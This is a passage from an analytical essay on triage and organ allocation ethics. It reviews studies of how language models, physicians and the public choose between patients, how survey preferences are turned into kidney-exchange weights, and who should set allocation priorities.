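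The principle chosen was much more strongly associated with the decision-maker (a committee, a medical team or an individual) than with the model. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.504 for the decision-maker, which is conventionally large, and 0.067 for the model, which is negligible.

The first figure has a serious confound, because almost all the justice cases involved committees. For the three GPT models that the researchers analysed more closely, 324 responses to justice cases concerned a committee, 27 a medical team and 6 an individual. Each case was answered by all three models, so there were 108 committee cases, nine team cases and two individual ones. A model whose answers did not depend on the decision-maker would still seem to favour justice when a committee decides, as an invented example shows.

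| | Committee decides | Individual decides |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 100 | 100 |
| Cases with a justice option | 90 | 5 |
| Justice chosen, at 60% of those cases | 54 | 3 |

A hypothetical model could pick justice in 60% of the cases that offer it, regardless of who makes the decision. Cramér's V between the decision-maker and choosing justice would still be about 0.56, higher than the figure in the study, because each kind of case offers different options, not because the model defers to committees.

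The researchers recognised that they could not reliably estimate the effect on justice, and they also analysed each of the other principles using only the cases where it was an option. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did, and the odds of choosing beneficence were 4.2 times as high. This analysis removes part of the confound, but the opposing principle can still vary. Autonomy and beneficence were almost never paired with justice, the principle the models favoured most, in individual cases, but they probably often were in committee cases. Nonmaleficence was never paired with justice in the final set, and it was the only one of the three to show no significant effect of the decision-maker, as one would expect if the opposing principle explained much of the result.

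A better test would keep each story fixed and change only who decides. If the effect persisted, it would matter to hospitals, because staff could change a recommendation by writing "the committee must decide" instead of "the patient must decide". Some sensitivity to who decides would be proper, since a patient may refuse a treatment for reasons that a committee could not use to deny it to her. The model should distinguish between who has the right to decide and what would be best, but a single-letter answer cannot show whether it does.

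The low figure for model identity is also easy to misread because it compares only how often each model chose each principle overall. Two models could disagree about many individual cases and still have the same totals. If one model chose justice in only the first 50 of 100 cases and the other in only the last 50, their totals for justice would be identical, although they disagreed about every case.

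### Divided doctors and consistent models

Chandak and colleagues compared the choices of models and physicians case by case. They gave each model each of 50 dilemmas ten times and asked a panel of 25 physicians to answer each dilemma once. Physicians had reviewed and often rewritten the cases, and had rejected more than half of the candidates they saw. The panel disagreed a great deal: in 24 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option, and the median level of disagreement was equivalent to a split of 18 to 7.

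A typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The average correlation between how much a model's answers varied and how much the physicians disagreed was almost exactly zero. Models were just as consistent when the researchers no longer told them to choose, and they still recommended one of the options in about 99% of responses. Models were also more consistent than people in the kidney study, where 17.3% of human answers across the 14 pairs went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% of each model's answers.

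These comparisons set one model's repeated answers against single answers from many people. No physician on the panel answered the same case twice, so individual physicians might be as consistent as the models, and the panel's disagreement might come entirely from differences between physicians. Dickerson and colleagues reply that their comparison suits a system in use, where a single model answers the same kind of question repeatedly. That is a fair reason to care about the contrast, but it does not show that a model is more decisive than a doctor.

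A model's explanation might not reveal that a case was contested in this way. Written answers from the models mentioned, on average, 86% of the principles that favoured either option, yet the models' final choices hardly varied. A doctor who read one balanced answer might reasonably think the model could have recommended either option, even though nine more requests would probably have produced the same recommendation.

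Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to the four principles. Physicians and AI tools had labelled each option as promoting a principle (+1), violating it (−1) or neither (0). For each principle *v*, Δᵥ is the first option's label minus the second's, and the method finds the weights wᵥ that best fit this equation:

log-odds of choosing the first option = Σ wᵥ × Δᵥ

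Suppose the first option promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, and the second does the reverse. Then Δ is 2 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. If a model's weights are 0.5 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy, the log-odds are 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −1, so it should choose the first option about 27% of the time. The researchers then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Eight of the 12 models had profiles within the range found among individual physicians. For the other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, autonomy had a share of between 6% and 13%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. OpenAI, which makes GPT 5.2, partly funded the study.

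The exact shares are sensitive to how the options are labelled. When eight physicians relabelled the options without seeing the original labels, they agreed with those labels 70% of the time, and the new labels changed the top principle for half of the models. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians mostly stayed the same. It is therefore safer to conclude that GPT 5.2 differs from this panel than to say exactly how much weight it gives to autonomy.

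The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, so a hospital's choice of supplier could change the advice its doctors get. Zhao and colleagues described models as converging on justice, but they used different cases and compared totals. They also had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether physicians would have chosen justice as often in the same cases.

### Training a model to choose as people do

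Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on examples, can bring its choices closer to people's. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,960 choices between kidney patients, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more from each person. Qwen-3-14B, a fairly small model, improved most. Its accuracy in predicting the test choices rose from 58% to 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. When people could also choose to flip a coin, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%.

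A simple decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% without the coin option and 64% with it. A hospital could therefore get similar predictions for patients described by three numbers from a model whose every step it can inspect.

The model's input described the two patients but not the person choosing, so some of the remaining errors reflect disagreement between people rather than a failure to learn. If 70 people out of 100 would choose one patient and 30 the other, no single answer can match more than 70 of them. The similar scores of the tuned model and the decision tree suggest that both may be near the highest accuracy possible without knowing who is choosing.

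The same problem affects indecision. Before fine-tuning, none of these models chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but they missed more than 75% of the cases where a person had flipped a coin. In more than 60% of the cases where a model flipped one, the person had chosen a patient. Suppose 40% of people choose the first patient in a pair, 25% choose the second and 35% flip a coin. A model trained to give the most accurate single answer will choose the first patient every time and miss every coin flip. To learn when people hesitate, a model would have to predict all three percentages, and Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the whole distribution of choices.

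### What a forced choice can show

These experiments are best at revealing a model's relative weights. Changing one fact at a time showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, which its developer probably never intended. The experiments can also show whether a model's choices are stable. When Chandak and colleagues reworded the morally relevant sentences in their cases, three leading models changed their answers less than 9% of the time on average, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. When the researchers reversed the moral content of those sentences, the figure rose to 23%. Libert and colleagues had found much larger effects of rewording in some cases, and an average below 9% can also include a few large reversals.

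The facts a researcher chooses to mention also influence the answer. If two patients differ only in their number of dependants and the model can't opt to toss a coin, it has to use dependants to make a principled choice, even if it would otherwise ignore them. The American Medical Association's code would exclude that fact if it were used as a measure of social worth. A model that agrees with the public on such a pair has therefore made a choice that hospital policy might forbid, and one that chooses at random looks unreliable.

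Each case in the four studies had two patients or two courses of action, and none asked a model to share out a whole supply. A mass-casualty incident might involve forty injured people, six ambulances and reports that change every few minutes. A model could choose sensibly between pairs and still send all six ambulances to the patients who need the most surgery, because it never compared how many people each plan would save. The studies also tested the models' default priorities, but a hospital would normally give a model its own triage policy. How well the model followed that policy would then matter more than its defaults.

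The models also change quickly. The newest ones in the four studies date from the spring of 2026, and their developers have since released successors. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* reports that, in its test of written reasoning, the more capable configurations randomised in 98% of trials and the lighter ones in 72%, which hints that newer models may randomise more often. But this comparison covers only five configurations, and a developer could reverse the pattern with the next round of training.

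### Whether matching people is the right standard

Models are worth comparing with people because allocation decisions affect the public, who have not agreed to a software company's priorities. If most people would give the kidney to Patient A, a model's decision to draw lots needs to be justified to them. The model's answer may still be better, because it follows the medical profession's rule against penalising patients for their illness and because a majority can be wrong about what a patient deserves. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* therefore describes the difference between models and people without endorsing either.

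Someone who wants a model to match people still has to decide whether it should match the majority's choice or the distribution of choices. Suppose 72% of physicians would choose the first patient in a given type of case and 28% the second. Over the next 1,000 such cases, a model that matches the majority would treat the first patient every time, while one that matches the distribution would treat the first in about 720 cases and the second in about 280.

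The second model reproduces the physicians' disagreement but is hard to justify to the patients. It amounts to a lottery whose odds come from the spread of opinion, although perhaps none of the physicians thought a lottery was fair. A patient would get a 28% chance because 28% of physicians thought her claim was the stronger one, whereas in Broome's weighted lottery her chance depends on how strong her claim is. Two patients with identical records could also be treated differently for no medical or moral reason, which is one of the things written triage rules are meant to prevent.

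Consistency is therefore acceptable in itself, but it becomes a problem when the priority behind it is mistaken or belongs to a small minority, because a single model can then apply that priority to every patient in every hospital that uses it. When 25 physicians disagree, a patient can at least ask for a second opinion. Chandak and colleagues consider restoring some of that variety by consulting several models with different priorities, but somebody would have to choose the models and decide how to combine their votes.

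Dickerson and colleagues recommend that systems show several defensible options, with an estimate of how often people would choose each. A triage officer could then see that a case is contested, without the system settling it by a lottery based on survey responses. This works only while the officer makes the decision. A model that assigned a kidney itself would have to make one choice when people were split 72 to 28, and the split does not determine whether it should follow the majority, hold a lottery or apply a rule that most respondents would reject.

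## Learning priorities from people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues compared the rankings of language models with those of 289 people who had originally taken part in a study of kidney exchange, where software looks for the best way for patients to swap incompatible donors. Most exchanges give the software weights that favour some patients over others, and committees often set these weights ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate such weights from the choices of ordinary people.

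### From choices to weights

To decide which facts about patients to show, the team first asked 100 people to name four attributes that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. Dependants came fourth, with 18 and 5, and the team kept only the first three. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. Open questions also miss attributes that people would accept but don't think of, and Freedman and colleagues suspect that this happened with criminal records.

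Each of the 289 respondents then judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients, which produced 8,092 choices. The team turned these into weights with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. If patients *i* and *j* have weights wᵢ and wⱼ, then:

chance that a respondent prefers *i* to *j* = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three patients, here called J, K and L, and 100 choices for each pair. J beats K 63 times, J beats L 72 times and K beats L 58 times. If J's weight is 1, the best-fitting weights are 0.57 for K and 0.40 for L. The formula then predicts that J will beat K 64% of the time (1/1.57), J will beat L 71% and K will beat L 59%. The fit is not exact because the model assumes that odds multiply. Multiplying J's odds against K (63 to 37) by K's odds against L (58 to 42) gives 70 expected wins for J against L, compared with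 the actual 72.

The real survey gave these results. (The share for the third patient follows from the other seven.)

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, no cancer | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, no cancer | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, no cancer | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
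| 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, no cancer | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

These numbers measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how much more important they think that patient's transplant is, so they are not fairness weights in the sense used so far. The first patient's weight is more than four times the second's, but Freedman and colleagues say this does not make saving the first more than four times as important. Respondents also never had to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another. The team therefore used the weights only to break ties.

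### Breaking ties between sets of swaps

The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then compares the sets of swaps that reach that number and picks the one whose recipients have the highest total weight. A set with three transplants always beats a set with two, whoever the patients are.

Tie-breakers rarely matter when a hospital ranks patients one by one, but they matter a great deal in a kidney exchange, because many different sets of swaps can produce the same number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. About 62% of patients found a match, whether or not the weights were used. All eight kinds of patient were matched at about the same rate without the weights, but when the weights were applied, patients at the top of the table found a match nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Almost all of the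 difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has type O blood and can receive a kidney only from a type O donor.

The results hardly changed when the team replaced the weights with numbers that kept the same order but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993. The two sets of weights can still lead to different choices. Under the original weights, treating the first and last patients in the table scores higher (1.003) than treating the second and third (0.339), but under the equal steps it scores lower (1.993 against 1.997). Such conflicts evidently had little effect in the simulation. A survey used this way is mainly needed to find the right order, which is much easier than finding out how much each patient's claim should count.

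Freedman and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights. A real exchange would need to consider more than two ages and take advice from patients, donors and surgeons.

### When people would rather toss a coin

The respondents had to pick a patient in every pair. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested how forcing a choice affects people's answers. Two groups were given 15 kidney cases, and only one group could choose to toss a coin.

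| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could toss a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | – |

People who could toss a coin did so in about 30% of their answers. If an analyst ignores those answers, the more popular patient gets 89% of the votes. If a coin toss counts as half a vote for each patient, the figure is 77%. Neither matches the 83% that patient got when people had to choose. If the people who could toss a coin were otherwise like those who had to choose, the ones who wanted to toss would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced. They did lean towards one patient, but many of them thought this was not a good enough reason to decide.

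McElfresh and colleagues describe a case where the difference is extreme. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Nearly everyone who has to choose picks the lighter drinker, but most people toss a coin if they can. If 95 out of 100 forced answers favoured the lighter drinker, the Bradley-Terry model would give that patient 19 times the other's weight. An optimiser that used those figures as fairness weights would rank one transplant for someone who has three drinks a week above 18 transplants for people who have four.

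Recording coin tosses avoids this mistake, but it is still unclear why people toss. In a larger study, the team tested several explanations on the answers of 106 people who had tossed a coin at least once. The best explanation was that they tossed when the patients seemed nearly equal for 27% of them, and when both patients had strong claims for 21%. Other explanations fitted some of the rest, but for 28% the best predictor was a neural network that offered no explanation. Someone who thinks the patients are equal should be content for the software to pick either, while someone who thinks both have strong claims may want an actual lottery, even if one claim is slightly stronger.

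### Answers that change between sessions

Surveys of this kind usually question each person once, so they cannot show whether the same person would answer differently next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave participants the same six cases about allocating kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 people analysed gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time in the three easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time in the three contested ones. Only five never changed an answer.

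People do not seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness. In the contested cases, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one case. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients scored similarly under the weights estimated from all their choices. In the case with those response times, the group split 53% to 47%, while individuals stuck to their usual answer 86% of the time, so most of the disagreement was between people. The same may be true of the physicians whom Chandak and colleagues questioned only once, though Boerstler and colleagues studied members of the public.

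Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session. On average, models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 77.7% for models of different people. Much of the inconsistency within a person comes from fitting each model to so few answers. When the researchers simulated respondents who applied a single rule perfectly, models fitted to different sessions still agreed only 89.3% of the time.

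Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, and more often in harder cases. The researchers trained models to predict each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for the 147 whose answers and apparent priorities both stayed steady. Predictions for the less steady group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

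Some of the more consistent people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, software should learn from their first session, but if they had worked out what they cared about, it should learn from their last. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

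### Reasoning that a weighted sum misses

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would choose between patients. Many models in this field give each attribute a fixed weight and add up the results. Some participants reasoned roughly this way, awarding points to each patient, but ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute unevenly. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. Others counted dependants only if they were young, so the weight of one fact depended on another.

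Several people cared whether a patient had dependants, but not how many. Suppose a respondent thinks having a child is worth ten extra years of life, and that a second child adds nothing. A weighted sum that has to give every child the same weight might value each child at five years.

| Choice | Respondent picks | Model picks |
|---|---|---|
| No children and 17 years gained, or one child and 10 years | The parent (20 to 17) | The patient without children (17 to 15) |
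| One child and 13 years gained, or two children and 10 years | The parent of one (23 to 20) | The parent of two (20 to 18) |

The model gets both cases wrong, although the respondent's rule is simple and consistent. Freedman and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating a separate weight for each of their eight patients. That soon becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. The five attributes in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study allow 5.76 million different comparisons.

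A more flexible model could learn thresholds, but some of the people interviewed had no settled rule to learn. Four of the 20 changed their opinions while explaining them. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant should not matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. The sample is small, and people's explanations may not match how they decide when not asked to explain. Still, the interviews suggest that some changes between sessions come from people reconsidering, and software should not simply average those changes away as noise.

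### What people prioritise when ventilators run out

The kidney studies describe a permanent shortage. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (Keßler and Krumpal, 2025) instead asked about an emergency in which two patients need one ventilator. The 1,998 respondents, from North America and Europe, each judged ten pairs of patients with randomly assigned attributes. In the last five pairs, they could also choose a random draw. The table shows how much each attribute changed a patient's chance of being picked in the first five pairs, averaged over the other attributes.

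| Attribute | Change in the chance of being picked (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival instead of 20% | +29.9 |
| 50% chance of survival instead of 20% | +18.6 |
| Aged 75 instead of 25 | −28.3 |
| Aged 50 instead of 25 | −11.5 |
| Has children | +9.4 |
| Vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Does volunteer work | +3.8 |
| Overweight | −3 |
| Disabled | −1 (not statistically significant) |
| Already on a ventilator | No effect |

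Patients' chance of survival and age influenced respondents' choices most, and by almost the same amount. If the effects simply add up, respondents would have split nearly evenly between a 25-year-old with a 20% chance of survival and a 75-year-old with an 80% chance. Under the Pittsburgh framework, the 75-year-old would get the ventilator, with 1 point against the 25-year-old's 4 (fewer points mean higher priority), because age is used only to break ties. But the average respondent was 36, and Keßler and Krumpal suggest that older people might give older patients more priority.

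Respondents also rated eight procedures from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair). Treating the patients with the best prognosis averaged 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Treating the youngest first averaged 4.4, and treating the sickest first averaged 4.2. A random lottery had the lowest average, 2.4. Respondents disagreed more about the lottery, rewarding people's usefulness to others, and "first come, first served", each with a standard deviation of 1.5. Ratings matched choices fairly well. The effect of an 80% chance of survival was 31.6 points larger among respondents who rated the prognosis rule as fair than among those who did not.

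These ratings would be hard to program. Prioritizing the sickest patients and prioritizing those with the best prognosis both scored above 4, but these rules often favor different patients. And although people rated the lottery as least fair, 61.6% of them chose a random draw at least once, and they did so in 20.3% of the pairs where they could. People may dislike a lottery that ignores every difference between patients, but some want one for particular cases.

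An average effect can also conceal disagreement. Keßler and Krumpal interpret the figure of −1 for disability as showing that nearly everyone ignored disability. But the same figure could arise if some people favoured disabled patients and about as many penalised them. A hospital would want to know which is true, because a policy of ignoring disability would satisfy nearly everyone in the first case but neither side in the second.

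### Which attributes and whose answers

Large surveys have the same difficulty across countries. The Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, asked people what a driverless car should do if it must harm either its passengers or pedestrians. The scenarios varied in features such as the demographics of the people at risk. Keßler and Krumpal cite the experiment, along with later work by the same group, as evidence that preferred solutions to moral dilemmas vary considerably between cultures.

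Pooling the answers can hide this variation. Suppose 70% of people in one region would save a younger person over an older one, and 40% would in another. If 9,000 respondents come from the first region and 1,000 from the second, the pooled figure is 67%, or 55% if each region counts equally. Software trained on either figure would favour the younger person, against the majority in the second region.

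People's answers also depend on which attributes researchers show them. A study that describes people by their demographics will produce weights for demographics. Freedman and colleagues note that if they had included race, their program might have learned to use it.

Leaving out an attribute can also distort the weights of the attributes that researchers include. Freedman and colleagues told respondents the patients' ages but not how many years of life each would gain. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, eight of the 20 people used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. The low weights of 70-year-olds in the kidney exchange study may therefore partly reflect a belief that a transplant would give them fewer years. If a designer put those weights into a score that already included the years gained, the software would count those years twice.

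### Combining people who disagree

Even if everyone's priorities were clear, stable and complete, somebody would still have to choose how to combine them. Suppose three people rank the ventilator patients A, B and C from the section on theories of justice. One counts expected years of life, another counts lives saved, and the third favours whoever has had the fewest healthy years.

| Voter's aim | First | Second | Third |
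|---|---|---|---|
| Most years of life | A | B | C |
| Most lives | B | C | A |
| Priority to the worst off | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is circular, although each voter is consistent. If the group votes on one pair at a time and drops the loser, the order of the votes determines who gets the ventilator. C wins if the group starts with A against B, A wins if it starts with B against C, and B wins if it starts with A against C. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three patients the same weight, since each wins three of six comparisons. It would therefore predict an even split in every pair, when the actual split is always two to one.

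Methods can also disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose 51 people rank the patients by years of life (A, B, C) and 49 by lives saved (B, C, A). A beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so a majority vote gives A the ventilator. But B beats C by 100 to 0, so B wins 149 of its 200 comparisons and A wins only 102. The Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks B first, with about twice A's weight, and predicts that 67% of people would choose B over A, although only 49% did.

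C causes this reversal even though it is nobody's first choice. If the survey had included only A and B, both methods would have chosen A. Freedman and colleagues mention an alternative in which researchers fit a model to each person's choices and let the models vote on each new case. This keeps individual views separate for longer, but the designer still has to choose a voting rule, and models of the three voters above would produce the same cycle.

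## Who should set the priorities

Suppose a region is writing a ventilator rule for the next epidemic and has to choose between saving the most lives and saving the most years of life. Patient A has a 50% chance of survival and would then live another 45 years, while Patient B has a 90% chance and would live another 20. B gets priority if the aim is to save the most lives, and A does if it is to save the most years. An intensive care doctor thinks she should choose because she has treated hundreds of such patients. A man with muscular dystrophy wants a say because the rule may determine whether he lives. The health minister thinks the choice is hers because voters elected her government.

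The doctor's claim to set the priorities rests on her expertise. This is a strong reason to trust her figure of 90%, but a weak reason to let her choose between saving more lives and saving more years of life, because medical training doesn't settle that choice. The man's claim rests on being affected by the decision, not on knowing more than others. But A and B are affected too, and they would want opposite rules. The minister's claim rests on her public office. She can bind every hospital in the region and voters can remove her, though a rule she has the authority to make can still be unjust.

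### Doctors, committees and ethicists

One argument for letting treating doctors set priorities is that they know the patient's condition and how many beds are left. Battisti and Mannelli (2025), in *Who decides who goes first?*, add an argument from professional duty, though they go on to reject giving doctors this role. A charter drafted by American and European medical bodies requires physicians to promote their patients' interests and the fair distribution of society's health resources. On that view, allocation is already part of the doctor's job. But the two duties can conflict, and the American Medical Association's code makes the patient's well-being the primary one. Under the code, physicians should contribute their expertise to allocation policies, which is different from setting policy at the bedside.

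The main objection to letting treating doctors set the priorities is that nobody examines the values they use. If one doctor counts lives and the doctor on the next shift counts years, the first would give the ventilator to B and the second would give it to A. Battisti and Mannelli also worry about bias and emotion, and mention that many doctors see an important difference between withdrawing a treatment and never starting it.

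Battisti and Mannelli argue that treating doctors should apply criteria that others have chosen, even if only those doctors have the facts about their patients. Their reason is that those facts are needed to apply a criterion but not to choose one. They concede that some discretion will remain because no criteria cover every case.

A triage committee can make decisions more consistent, but it doesn't always set the priorities. The Pittsburgh triage team applies a framework that others wrote, whereas a group of clinicians from the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care wrote and published criteria for intensive care during the first wave of COVID-19. Battisti and Mannelli credit this as the first effort to make such criteria transparent, but they think doctors alone usually lack the expertise to justify the moral, legal and economic parts of a rule. Adding laypeople doesn't guarantee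 better judgement, as the Seattle dialysis committees showed when they favoured parents and churchgoers. A committee can instead add lawyers, economists, patient advocates and ethicists, but it still needs a way to decide when its members disagree.

Ethicists' expertise may not settle which priorities are right. Battisti and Mannelli define that expertise modestly, as the ability to justify a judgement coherently rather than to make true judgements. Ethicists can expose a bad argument or a circular set of preferences, as Beckstead and Ord did, but a good ethicist could defend counting lives as coherently as counting years.

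Someone who believes that moral truths exist and that ethicists are more likely than others to find them could give ethicists more authority. The region would then have to decide which ethicists to follow. Harris and Williams both thought hard about QALYs and reached opposite conclusions. A patient who would die under Williams's rule has no obvious reason to defer to him rather than to Harris.

### The public, by survey or by deliberation

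A survey can reach thousands of people who would never sit on a hospital committee and count each of them equally. Almost anyone might need a ventilator, so a survey lets many of the people who could be affected have a say. But respondents don't have to give reasons for their choices, and their answers can depend on the options and facts researchers present.

Elections have a stronger claim to settle a decision than surveys do, although supporters of surveys can point out that neither requires people to give reasons. Voters know they are choosing a government, every adult citizen can take part, and voters can reverse the result at the next election. People who answer questions about imaginary patients have not agreed to write a rule for real ones, and those outside the sample had no say. It is therefore better to use a survey as evidence for whoever sets the priorities than to let its results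 set them.

Public deliberation requires more of people. Organisers choose a panel by lot, give its members evidence and time to argue, and ask them to recommend a rule. This suits the subject because the interviews about kidney patients suggested that some people have no settled view on it.

However, a small panel can leave out some groups entirely. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly chosen panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of its members, compared with less than 1% for a panel of 100. Organisers can reserve seats for some groups, but they then have to choose which ones, just as they choose which experts the panel hears.

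After a week of evidence, the panel's members may also no longer think as the public does. Deliberation is meant to change their views, but this makes it harder for them to claim to speak for everyone else. A reasonable compromise is for the panel to publish its recommendation and reasons, and for an elected body to accept the recommendation or explain why not.

### Patients and disability groups

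People who live with an illness or disability often know things that others get wrong. In the German case discussed below, experts told the court that professionals often misjudge the circumstances of disabled people's lives. The German Disability Council, an alliance of associations, builds on this in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (April 2026), which argues that protection from discrimination is outside doctors' professional competence, so legislators should not leave it to medical societies.

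But other patients are affected too, and many of them have no organisation. Nobody knows who will have a heart attack next year, so those people cannot send a representative. If every organised group had a veto, the region might end up with no rule, and doctors would have to improvise again.

The Council wants its member associations to have at least as large a part in the consultations as the medical societies, though it is not asking for a veto. It also proposes trained patient representatives in hospitals, who would check that triage decisions rested on the patient's actual chance of survival and not on a stereotype. This would help even if the triage rule were perfect, because a doctor's estimate of that chance can be prejudiced.

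### Legislatures, courts and companies

A legislature can debate rules in public and make them binding on every hospital, and voters can replace its members at the next election. Those members usually know little about intensive care, but they can take advice and leave prognosis to doctors. More worryingly, they may share the prejudices of the people who elected them.

Courts can protect minorities against this, though voters have little control over them. In Germany, each chamber of the federal legislature appoints half of the constitutional court's judges, according to JURIST's *Germany legislature will enact law to protect COVID-19 patients with disabilities* (2021), so voters influence the court only indirectly. Judges are also better placed to find that a rule violates someone's rights than to decide how many points to assign to a chronic illness.

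The companies that build AI systems can claim to know how those systems behave, because they can test them on thousands of cases. They also can't avoid influencing priorities, because training affects whether a model asked who should get a ventilator names a patient, suggests a lottery or declines to choose. But testing doesn't establish how a model ought to behave. The company's customer is the hospital, and patients can neither vote the company out nor switch to another supplier.

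It would be better for a hospital to supply its own policy on priorities than to rely on being able to buy a different model. A hospital that chooses its supplier for price or speed may change who gets treated without meaning to. If the hospital supplies the policy, the company can use what it knows to show how reliably the model follows it, without deciding whose life comes first.

### The democratic argument

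Battisti and Mannelli conclude that a political representative should choose the criteria. Their main argument has roughly these steps:

1. A national health service gives every citizen a claim on its resources, so the criteria for rationing them affect all citizens.
2. Citizens are moral and legal equals, and should take part in collective decisions that affect them.
3. Allocation criteria rest on values. Reasonable people disagree about values and have no shared method for settling the disagreement, as science provides for facts.
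4. Majority rule can settle it while taking account of citizens' preferences.
5. The details are too complex for a referendum, so citizens should take part through representatives.
6. A political representative should therefore make the final choice of criteria.

Voters could elect this person directly, or an elected politician could appoint them. Experts would advise but not vote. Battisti and Mannelli suggest there could also be several representatives, for example three from the governing majority and two from the opposition. The representatives' choice would have to be lawful, workable and consistent with the medical evidence, treat like cases alike, and rest on reasons they could defend in public.

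The first two steps support wider participation than an election provides. Hospitals treat children and foreign residents, who usually cannot vote but may die under the rule. If being affected by the rule gives people a right to take part in setting it, somebody has to consult these patients or speak for them.

The fourth step needs more support, because a lottery between the competing proposals, like majority rule, would settle the matter and treat people equally. With two proposals, majority rule has the advantage of leaving fewer people under the one they opposed. With three, one majority can prefer the first to the second, another the second to the third, and another the third to the first, as happened with patients A, B and C in the previous section. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then determine the result.

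The fifth step assumes that representatives carry citizens' values into the decision, but people vote on taxes, schools and much else at the same time. If 60% of voters would rather count lives, they may still elect a minister who counts years because they like her tax plan. Battisti and Mannelli want representatives to explain themselves to the public throughout their term. The minister would then have to answer for the rule, but it still might not be the one voters wanted. Accountability is probably the better basis for the conclusion, because voters can question and remove a minister whose rule works badly, but not a panel of ethicists or a software company.

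Battisti and Mannelli also argue from consistency. Governments already decide how much to spend on hospitals and how much on schools, and few people object. Those decisions depend on values, so anyone who would stop politicians from setting triage rules has to explain why triage is different.

Battisti and Mannelli want politicians to choose criteria, not patients, just as legislatures write general sentencing laws. This answers the possible objection that sentencing a criminal also depends on values, yet few people want ministers to do it. Their argument holds as long as the politicians choose before they know who will need the ventilators. If a minister changed the rule while her brother was waiting for a bed, that would be too close to sentencing a particular prisoner.

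They then answer two objections, the first being that triage is too technical for politicians. They reply that anyone can understand whether to put the young before the old, favour the vaccinated or leave the choice to chance. This is true of the broad aims but less true of the numbers. A minister may support "some priority for disadvantaged areas" without realising how much the effect of a one-point deduction depends on where patients fall within the Pittsburgh score's risk bands. The experts who turn her aim into points have considerable power over the result, and they should at least show her which patients would gain and lose under each version.

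The second objection is that politicians might choose a discriminatory rule. Battisti and Mannelli reply that the experts on the committee would keep the choice within the law. In their view, anyone who still called the result catastrophic would have to say either that democratic methods may be inadequate elsewhere too or that experts have access to an objective moral truth. But a person can support both elections and rights that an election cannot remove. Battisti and Mannelli partly accept this when they require the choice to respect laws against discrimination, though how much protection that gives depends on how good the laws are.

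### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels and James Sabin start from the procedure instead. Their framework, "accountability for reasonableness", specifies how a fair decision-maker should proceed, in the hope that people who disagree about principles can still accept the process. It has four conditions:

- Publicity: the decisions and the reasons for them are open to everyone they affect.
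- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can justify to each other, would accept as relevant.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge decisions, and the decision-maker can change them in response.
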